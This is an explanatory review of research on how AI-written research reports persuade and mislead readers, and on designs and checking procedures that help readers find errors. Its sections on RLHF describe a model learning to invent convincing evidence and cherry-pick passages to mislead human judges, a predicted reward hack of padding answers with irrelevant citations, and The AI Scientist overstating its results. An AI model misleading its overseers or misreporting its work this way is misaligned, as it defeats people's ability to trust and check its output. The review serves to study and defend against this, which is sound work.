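The little feedback readers get is also biased, because they tend to check claims that clash with what they already know, as the academics described earlier did. They don't notice a confident error that sounds plausible, so it doesn't reduce their trust in the system as such errors did in the screenshot experiment. Readers also form impressions from easier tasks. A patient who has watched an assistant fix the grammar in dozens of emails may trust its "85% confident" claim about a drug interaction more as a result.

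## Does more evidence on the page make a wrong report more persuasive?

More evidence probably makes a wrong report more persuasive. People respond strongly to the number of factual claims an AI makes and rarely notice which ones are false. But most of this research comes from conversations in which an AI was told to argue for one side, and reading a report may be different. Detailed arguments may also help true conclusions more than false ones, at least among people who are already confident about the subject.

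### Persuasion by number of claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) is the largest study of how AI persuades. In it, 76,977 UK adults chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers used language models, checked against professional fact-checkers, to count and rate 466,769 factual claims.

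The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual never added more than a point.

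Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the settings that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the study. So a participant in the most persuasive settings would have read about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones, compared with 4.7 and 0.9 in an average conversation.

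The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell slightly, but it became no more persuasive. When the number of claims was the same, a larger share of false ones didn't make models more persuasive either. But the false claims don't seem to have made them less persuasive.

### AI against expert debaters

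*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It was then no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

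Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which the researchers say suggests that claims persuade whether or not they are true. With only 13 groups, that comparison is weak evidence by itself. But participants also seemed unable to spot the false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The feeling of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to false claims as to accurate ones.

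The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later.

### What carries over to research reports

The models in both studies had a side to argue, and a research agent usually doesn't. However, the DeepTRACE audit found that a slanted question can produce a one-sided report. The reader then gets many claims in favour of one answer, even though nobody asked the agent to persuade.

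A report is also a fixed text, but text can persuade without a conversation. The 2025 study included 200-word messages by two of its models. Conversations with the same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, which implies that the messages alone shifted opinions by about 7 points.

Reports can contain far more claims than these chats. In the DeepTRACE audit, answers from GPT-5's agent averaged about 124 relevant statements, more than three times the 37 claims in an AI conversation. We can't assume that persuasion keeps rising at that length, because readers may skim or give up. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most.

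The biggest gap in these studies is that they measure political opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. Someone who becomes more favourable to a housing policy hasn't necessarily acquired a false belief. The studies show that claims persuade people, but we can't use them to estimate $a_T$ and $a_F$, the shares of true and false claims that people accept.

### How votes can reward the look of sourcing

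A system can also become more persuasive without instructions to persuade, if its developers train it on what people like. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied what people like in answers from AI systems with web search. Users of a public website asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous systems and voted for the better one. The researchers collected about 12,600 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025.

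They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the probability that answer A beats answer B:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \beta x)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the general strengths of the two systems, $x$ is the difference between their answers on some feature, measured on a normalized scale, and $\beta$ is how strongly votes follow that feature. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209, so if two systems are equally strong and one answer is one unit ahead on citations, it should win about 55% of the time. For length, the figure is 58%.

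The researchers then had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so a response with a one-unit lead in either should win about 57% of votes. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and systems that search more widely may write better answers as well as cite more pages, so the study doesn't prove that adding an irrelevant link wins votes. In the experiment with random links described earlier, Ding and colleagues found that people trusted irrelevant links less than relevant ones. But those links were far off topic, while many of the irrelevant links in Search Arena led to loosely related pages, and their irrelevance is much harder to notice.

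Votes like these can affect how later systems write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, the process goes as follows:

1. People compare answers and choose the one they prefer, often without opening the links.
2. The developer trains a reward model, a second AI model that predicts which answer people would choose.
3. The chatbot writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more common.
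4. If people rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, the reward model will too. With the coefficients above, an irrelevant citation would earn about 93% of the credit of a supporting one.

Finding a page on the right topic is usually easier than finding one that contains the exact claim, so a system trained this way could raise its score by adding links without checking that they support the text. This is a prediction, because Miroyan and colleagues didn't train a system on their votes. They suggest that others could use the data to build reward models, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether citations support the claims.

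### An early test of the mechanism

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. The experiment used Llama 2, a small and now long outdated model from Meta. The model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In one version, the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the general chatbot site that later hosted Search Arena.

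The researchers paid 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the model's answers. The judges could read the passage, had three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct judgment. After the model was trained, they approved its answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. They accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers, up from 46.7% before the training. Their overall error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%, which is close to guessing.

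Before the training, some of the evidence the model invented was nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards, its invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. In one case it made up statistics, and the judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". It also picked out fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even judges who checked the passage.

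When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct instead, it became more accurate and misled judges far less often, so the problem lay mainly in what the reward measured. This suggests that developers of research products should reward the model for providing links that support the text, not just for pleasing users.

In the 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies. With open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The study also found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and that its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about how it trained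 each version to show whether user ratings caused the change.

### Advisors with a bad track record

Readers could protect themselves if they stopped trusting a system that kept misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor for up to five minutes each and could change their answers.

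In the first four rounds, some participants had an advisor that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth round the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants switched to its answer in that round.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each round? | Advisor had always been right | Advisor had always been wrong |
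|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participants unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: participants unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: participants confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3: participants confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Participants relied less on a bad advisor only if they learned the right answers. Without that feedback, the advisor's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, even in the third experiment, where the advisor argued against a correct answer that participants were confident in.

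People's opinions of the advisor changed more than their behaviour. In the first experiment, participants rated the bad advisor's reliability 2.5 out of 7 but still followed it 61% of the time. In the second, participants rated the bad advisor as wrong more often than the good one but followed both about equally. Noticing some of the bad advisor's errors apparently wasn't enough to make them distrust its next answer.

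Participants who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting the advisor, though those who said they enjoyed thinking hard were somewhat better at it. The participants in these three experiments were psychology students with no money at stake, so people making a real decision might be more careful.

### Does evidence persuade because it deserves to?

One reply is that evidence ought to persuade. A patient who reads ten accurate findings in favour of a treatment has good reason to view it more favourably. On this view, a system that is usually right will do more good by being convincing.

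Hackenburg and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that persuasive AI could leave people better informed, depending on how accurate it is and what it replaces. Much political advocacy is selective or misleading. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were far less so. A patient's alternative to an AI report may likewise be an advertisement or an internet forum rather than a conversation with a doctor.

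The third experiment by Jones and colleagues offers some direct support. Some participants got only a message stating the advisor's answer, with no reasons, while others had the full conversation. These are the results from the first four rounds, without feedback, for participants who initially disagreed with the advisor:

| What the advisor provided | Switched to a right answer | Switched to a wrong answer | Gap, in points |
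|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 25% | 32% | −7 |
| A conversation | 81% | 48% | 33 |

The conversation made both right and wrong answers more persuasive, but the effect was much larger for right answers. By the test used throughout, it therefore informed people as well as persuading them. An advisor arguing for a false answer may make contradictory claims that a participant can notice.

The gap of 33 points probably overstates the benefit. Each advisor in this comparison was either always right or always wrong, so its record could have affected the results. In the first round, before the advisor had a record, the rates were 65% and 59%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI also sometimes conceded that its assigned answer was wrong, which a finished report can't do.

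A fourth experiment separated the correctness of the advisor's final answer from the advisor's record. The AI persuaded people 78% of the time when its answer was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, although that difference could be due to chance. Human advisors were less persuasive overall, at 65% for right answers and 33% for wrong ones. The AI may be better than human advisors at making a weak case sound strong.

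The advantage of true answers also depends on how confident listeners already are in their own answers. Across all four experiments, the AI's estimated advantage when arguing for the truth was about 17 points among people who had been 90% confident, but only about 1 point among people who had been 50% confident. A lay user reading about an unfamiliar disease is more like the second group, so right and wrong conclusions may persuade them almost equally.

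Errors in real reports may also be harder to resist than those in these experiments, where the advisor often had to argue against the answer it would normally have given. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models argue more persuasively for positions they already favour. When a research agent makes an honest mistake, it is arguing for the answer it favours, so it may defend a false conclusion as persuasively as a true one.

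### Telling informing from persuading

Researchers could apply the earlier test to added evidence by taking reports whose conclusions they know to be true or false, making one version of each with little evidence and one with a lot, and randomly assigning readers to the versions. Let $\Delta_T$ and $\Delta_F$ be the amounts by which the extra evidence raises $a_T$ and $a_F$, respectively. The evidence informs readers if $\Delta_T$ is larger than $\Delta_F$.

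Even if the two are equal, more evidence can be worthwhile when the system is usually right. Suppose a share $\pi$ of its conclusions are true, and believing a false one does $k$ times as much harm as believing a true one does good. If both increases are positive, more evidence helps on balance if

$$\pi \, \Delta_T > k\,(1 - \pi)\, \Delta_F$$

Suppose evidence makes readers 10 percentage points more likely to accept any conclusion, true or false. If 90% of the conclusions are true, readers benefit overall as long as a false belief does less than nine times as much harm as a true belief does good. If only 60% are true, the limit is 1.5 times. The case for showing evidence is therefore strongest for accurate systems and low-stakes questions.

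The false conclusions in such a test should be mistakes that research agents actually make, shown with the links the agents attach. Researchers should also add each kind of evidence separately, because a page that supports the claim, a page that is only on the same topic and an extra unsourced statistic may have different effects. Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional AI Theta came close to doing this for links, but it used short answers and mostly accurate pages.

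## Which designs and habits help readers find errors?

Designs help most when they point readers to a specific doubtful claim and give them a quick way to check it. General warnings tend to make people accept less of everything, including correct answers. The most useful habit is to check the claims a decision depends on, then a random sample of the others. But checking links won't reveal what a report leaves out.

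### Marking doubtful figures

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 online workers to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of five tasks, the workers picked whichever of two SUVs had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and the others used an AI search tool that answered in sentences and showed no links. The AI tool ran on GPT-3.5 in early 2023, so it made mistakes that newer models might not, but people's reactions to them are still informative.

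People with the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with the search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate on the first four tasks. On the last task, the AI tended to give a Toyota's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, and 47% of the people using it chose correctly, compared with 93% of those with the search engine.

Of the 51 people who used the AI tool, the 27 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong vehicle, and the 24 who received correct information chose the right one. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again. They also rated the tool about as reliable as the search engine group rated theirs. Most of those who were misled after a single query had pasted in the whole question, while all 11 people who submitted four or more queries got correct information. Splitting a question into parts may therefore help,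 although people chose for themselves how to search.

In a second experiment, with 120 people, the tool ran on GPT-3, an older model that provided a probability for each number it wrote. The tool highlighted numbers with a probability of 50% or less in red. On the task where the AI tended to err, 26% of people without highlighting chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlighting and 58% of those who also saw the more probable numbers in green. All three groups did about equally well on the two easy tasks, so the highlighting doesn't seem to have led people to reject correct answers.

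The highlighting worked by prompting a second search. Among people who saw the highlighting and first asked for the full comparison, 15 of 31 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the hard task, compared with 5 of 24 on an easy one.

A second search was unusually likely to return the right figures in this experiment, because Spatharioti and colleagues had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task. A real system may repeat its mistake, or make it with high confidence and leave it unmarked. Even in the experiment, more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting still chose the wrong vehicle.

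### When warnings cost correct answers

Warnings helped less in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The 400 participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and could change their answers.

One group saw the plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's low-confidence words highlighted in red. The last group saw an argument without a stated answer, so they had to work it out.

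On the logic questions, highlighting and leaving the answer unstated made people better at rejecting wrong advice. People also seemed to reject more correct advice, though that difference could be due to chance. This drawback was clearer with the jars, where people who saw highlighting were less likely to adopt good advice in full, and people who had to work out the answer were more likely to ignore good advice altogether. These designs can therefore lower acceptance of right claims ($a_T$) as well as wrong ones ($a_F$).

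The reminder did better on the logic questions, where people who saw it relied more on correct advice and less on wrong advice. It had no such effect with the jars. Its wording was the same for correct and wrong advice, so it probably worked by making people think harder. Bo and colleagues warn that readers may learn to ignore a message that appears every time.

None of the three designs made final answers significantly more accurate. On the logic questions, participants were right 36% of the time alone and 46% after the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

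Highlighting probably helped more with the cars because a red number marked one fact that a second query could settle. In a logic question, the highlighted words were parts of an argument, so readers had nothing to look up. A research report is closer to the car example when it marks a specific figure and links to a page that contains it. If it marks half of its conclusions as uncertain, readers can do little except trust it less.

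### Showing the steps behind a figure

Some claims come from a calculation, so no web page contains them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* describes a way for readers to check them. Suppose a chatbot analyses visits to an online shop and reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandoned their carts. A reader who hovers over the number sees that the system selected mobile visits from South Africa, found that 67.3% of them added an item to the cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The reader can then tell that 31.3% is a share of all these visitors, not only of those who added an item.

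In the study's second experiment, 90 people rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four were wrong. Some misstated a result, for example by turning a ratio of 1,844 into "over 2,000". Others described one age group but used figures for all ages.

| What people saw with each claim | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
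| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Computer code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| The linked steps | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

The linked steps seem to have helped people enormously, but that display also marked every wrong claim in red, so it shows what happens when a system has already found its own errors. The code had no red marks, so it is a fairer test of whether seeing the work helps people find mistakes themselves. Seeing the code did help, even though 16 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no programming experience. The study measured only ratings, and how accurate people think a claim is may not match how they act on it.

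Visible errors also hurt the chatbot's reputation. People who saw the linked steps rated its overall reliability at 0.77, compared with 1.80 for those who saw the code, although both groups judged the same ten claims. A company that makes its chatbot's errors easy to see may therefore look worse than a competitor whose chatbot makes just as many.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictures of meals and choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it chose the wrong ingredient to replace.

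Some people saw the AI's advice immediately. Others used one of three designs that interrupted them: they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, had to press a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it. The study calls these designs cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how people did when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
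|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Advice after an interruption | 27% | 48% |

The interruptions helped when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Across all the meals, accuracy was almost the same with immediate advice (56%) as with interruptions (57%). Since the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, these averages imply that interruptions lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That estimate is rough and the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that interruptions made people benefit less from good advice.

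The three interrupting designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than waiting. People rated these designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also liked and trusted them slightly less on average, though those differences could be due to chance. Across the study, the people who most liked or trusted the system tended to do worst when it was wrong. People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to gain more from the interrupting designs. Their rate of fully correct swaps on the AI's mistakes rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% among the others.

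Readers can't always answer a question themselves before reading a report. A reader can look at a plate and guess that the rice has the most carbohydrates, but a patient may have no idea how a new drug affects the kidneys. That patient can still write down, before reading, what they are trying to decide and which facts would change their mind. Buçinca and colleagues didn't test this extension of answering first, but it takes little effort and gives the patient a list of the claims most worth checking.

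### Tying each claim to a passage

Claim-level auditing aims to make every statement in a report checkable on its own. Rasheed and colleagues propose that a system store a record for each claim, with the exact source passage, any reasoning that links the passage to the claim, and any passage that contradicts the claim. If a report claimed that a drug prevents strokes, for example, the record might quote one trial that found fewer strokes in patients over 60 and another that found no difference. A reader would quickly see that the claim is too strong.

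Their proposal includes four measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to a source.
- **Soundness** is the share of citations whose source actually supports the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts among the sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

The third measure addresses hidden disagreement between sources, which ordinary citation checks miss. Many search tools rank pages by how closely their meaning matches the query, so a study that supports a treatment and one that refutes it can both rank highly. A system that blends the two into one cautious sentence hides the disagreement, even if every link works.

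However, contradiction transparency counts only conflicts among the sources the system retrieved, so a system that never finds an opposing study loses no points for omitting it. The record may also be unreliable if a model writes it afterwards to justify a finished sentence, as can happen with citations and displayed reasoning.

The proposal is a design argument and includes no test with readers. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which matching paragraphs helped readers catch more errors than a model's explanation did, but led them to reject more correct answers than the full article did. This may be because a short passage can leave out the sentence that confirms a claim. A good audit record should therefore let readers open the surrounding page.

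### How well experts and AI checkers judge reports

People find it hard to check a report even with full access to the literature. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed questions from their own research area, and AI systems wrote reports answering them. The specialists then judged whether the wider literature, and not just the cited page, supported individual claims.

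A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers knew. The specialists knew there were such tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of the 143 test claims, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists must have missed at least a quarter of the planted errors.

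They did much better when they audited an AI checker. In each round, a checker searched for evidence and gave a verdict with reasons. Where it disagreed with the current verdict, the specialist compared the two arguments and kept the better-supported one. Accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4% after one round, 85.3% after two and 90.9% after three, with a stronger checker each time.

The study's percentages for the first round correspond to these numbers of claims:

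| Specialist's first verdict | AI checker's verdict | Claims | Specialist right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists adopted most of the checker's good corrections and rejected most of its bad ones. But when both were wrong, the audit fixed nothing. Disagreement triggers the audit, so an error they share can go unreviewed.

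A lay user can't expect the same improvement, because the specialists could judge whether a checker's reasons made sense and spent a long time on the task. Building the full set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim.

Huang and colleagues also compared AI checkers working alone on 621 claims. SAFE, an older fact-checker, searches the web but reads only the snippets. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that they used as a checker. DeepFact-Eval, their own system, reads documents and asks follow-up questions about details. The last column below is an estimate from the published figures.

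| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims it passed | Unsupported claims it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 23% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | about 20% |

SAFE rejects most claims, supported or not, because a snippet rarely contains all the evidence. GPT-Researcher passes almost every claim, so its approval means little. DeepFact-Eval is much better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, but it still passes about a fifth of the unsupported ones. Its lead may also be somewhat inflated, because earlier versions of the same system proposed many of the corrections behind the final verdicts, and the researchers acknowledge that this process can tune a benchmark to a checker's style. All these checkers ran on models from 2025, and newer models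 may do better.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

A lay user can easily check a report by asking another AI system whether it is right. How much this helps depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose a report contains 8 false claims and each checker misses a quarter of false claims on average. One checker would leave an average of 2 undetected. Adding a second checker whose misses are unrelated to the first's would reduce that to 0.5, but adding one that misses exactly the same claims would still leave 2.

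In the first round of the specialists' audit, the specialists and the AI checker made almost unrelated mistakes. The specialists were wrong on 56 test claims and the checker on 39. Both were wrong on 16 claims, close to the roughly 15 expected if their mistakes were independent. This helps explain why combining them worked so well.

Two AI systems have more reasons to make the same mistakes. They may have learned from the same texts, and their searches may return the same misleading page. If the second system reads the first one's report, it may also accept its framing of the question. Rasheed and colleagues point out that AI reviewers often see only the evidence the writing agent collected, so they can check whether the report is consistent with that evidence but can't notice problems with the evidence itself.

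One example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. Its task was to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. Accuracy improved, but training took 23% more computation. Its paper still reported "improved training efficiency" and cited the accuracy gain as evidence. A reviewer that only compares the paper's text with its accuracy figures would find nothing wrong.

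A second AI system can still help find errors even if it shares some of the first one's. When Huang and colleagues had AI agents audit each other, every pairing did better than the audited agent alone, even when both agents used the same underlying model but searched differently. The results depended more on what evidence the agents had found than on which one made the final decision. So it is probably best to give the second system a single claim, without the report or its links, and ask it to do its own search for evidence for and against. The reader should then open the page it relies on.

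### A procedure for checking one report

A reader with limited time has to check the claims their decision depends on, plus a random sample of the others to estimate how reliable the rest of the report is.

1. List the claims that would change the decision if they were false, such as a dose, a price or a legal deadline. Check all of them, against a second independent source if the stakes are high.
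2. Number the other factual claims and let a random number generator choose which to check. Picking the ones that look odd is also worthwhile, but it says little about the rest, because many errors look plausible.
3. On each cited page, search for a name or number instead of the report's wording. Compare who or what the source studied, the size of the effect and how certain the source is.
4. Count a claim as unsupported if the page doesn't contain it or supports only a weaker version.

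The targeted checks have to come first because random checks will probably miss the claims that matter. A reader who checks 5 of 60 claims at random has only a 1 in 12 chance of checking any particular claim.

For the random checks, let $q$ be the share of claims that are unsupported. The chance that $n$ checks all come out clean is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If 15% of claims are unsupported, five checks miss them all with probability $0.85^5$, or 44%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader needs $0.85^n \le 0.05$, which gives

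$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.85} \approx 18.4$$

so 19 checks. At three minutes each, they take almost an hour. In a report with only 60 claims, 16 checks are enough, because each clean claim leaves fewer places for the nine unsupported ones to be.

The same formula shows what a clean sample is worth. Suppose a reader checks $n$ claims and finds no errors. The upper 95% bound on $q$ is the rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, so $(1-q)^n = 0.05$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, and $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$. The bound is therefore about

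$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean checks | Chance of this result if 15% are unsupported | Exact upper bound | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 20% | 26% | 30% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% | 16% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 9.5% | 10% |

A report can therefore pass five checks even if almost half of its claims are unsupported. The checks are still worth doing, because a very bad report will usually fail. If half of the claims are unsupported, a reader who checks five claims has a 97% chance of finding at least one of them.

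These figures assume that the reader recognizes every unsupported claim they check. If the reader recognizes only 80% of them, a report with 15% unsupported claims appears to have 12%. A reader who checks five claims will then find no unsupported ones 53% of the time, and needs to check 24 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A reader who finds one error in five checked claims has good reason to stop relying on any claim they haven't checked. The estimated error rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to about 72%, which is too wide to estimate the report's quality.

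### What sampling can't find

Random checks can only test sentences in the report, so a reader could find all 60 claims supported and not notice that a drug interaction or an unfavourable study is missing.

Searching separately for the opposite conclusion is a better way to find omissions. Someone who asked why a treatment works can start a new conversation, ask for the best evidence that it doesn't, and compare the sources. Each report may be one-sided, as in the DeepTRACE audit, but together they may show where the evidence conflicts. For health questions, a recent guideline or systematic review can serve the same purpose, because these usually require a search for all the relevant studies.

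Checking whether a sample of cited sources support the report's claims doesn't catch bad sources, such as an outdated page or one selling the product it describes. For the few claims that the conclusion depends on, readers should look at who published the page, when, and where its figures came from.

### Who else could check

It makes little sense for every reader to spend an hour on checking that someone else could do once. Any of a Wikipedia article's many readers can correct an error for the rest, but a research report written for one patient may have only one reader, so nobody else is likely to notice a mistake.

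The companies that provide these systems are best placed to check each report before the reader sees it. At the costs reported for DeepFact-Eval, checking 60 claims would cost roughly $13 in groups of ten, or about $70 one at a time. That is too expensive for most casual questions but may be reasonable for a medical or legal report, and companies could check only the main conclusions. They could then remove claims that fail or show the conflicting passage. Companies may be reluctant to do this, because the checks cost money and visible errors make a product look unreliable.

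Independent auditors don't have that conflict, and they can check far more claims than a reader can. If an auditor checked 300 random claims from a product's reports and found no unsupported ones, the upper bound on the rate of unsupported claims would be about 1%. Auditors should also publish how many correct claims a product's warnings discourage people from believing, since a system could look safe by marking everything as doubtful. But an audit measures a product's average performance on a certain date, so a patient can't use it to find which sentence in today's report is wrong. It also goes out of date when the company changes the model.

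Journals and news sites could help readers find errors by giving automated checkers access to paywalled pages and clearly labelling articles they have corrected or retracted. Organisations that publish or pay for AI-assisted reports could require the source passage behind each important claim before accepting a report. This would probably have exposed the invented references in Deloitte's report before the Australian government published it.
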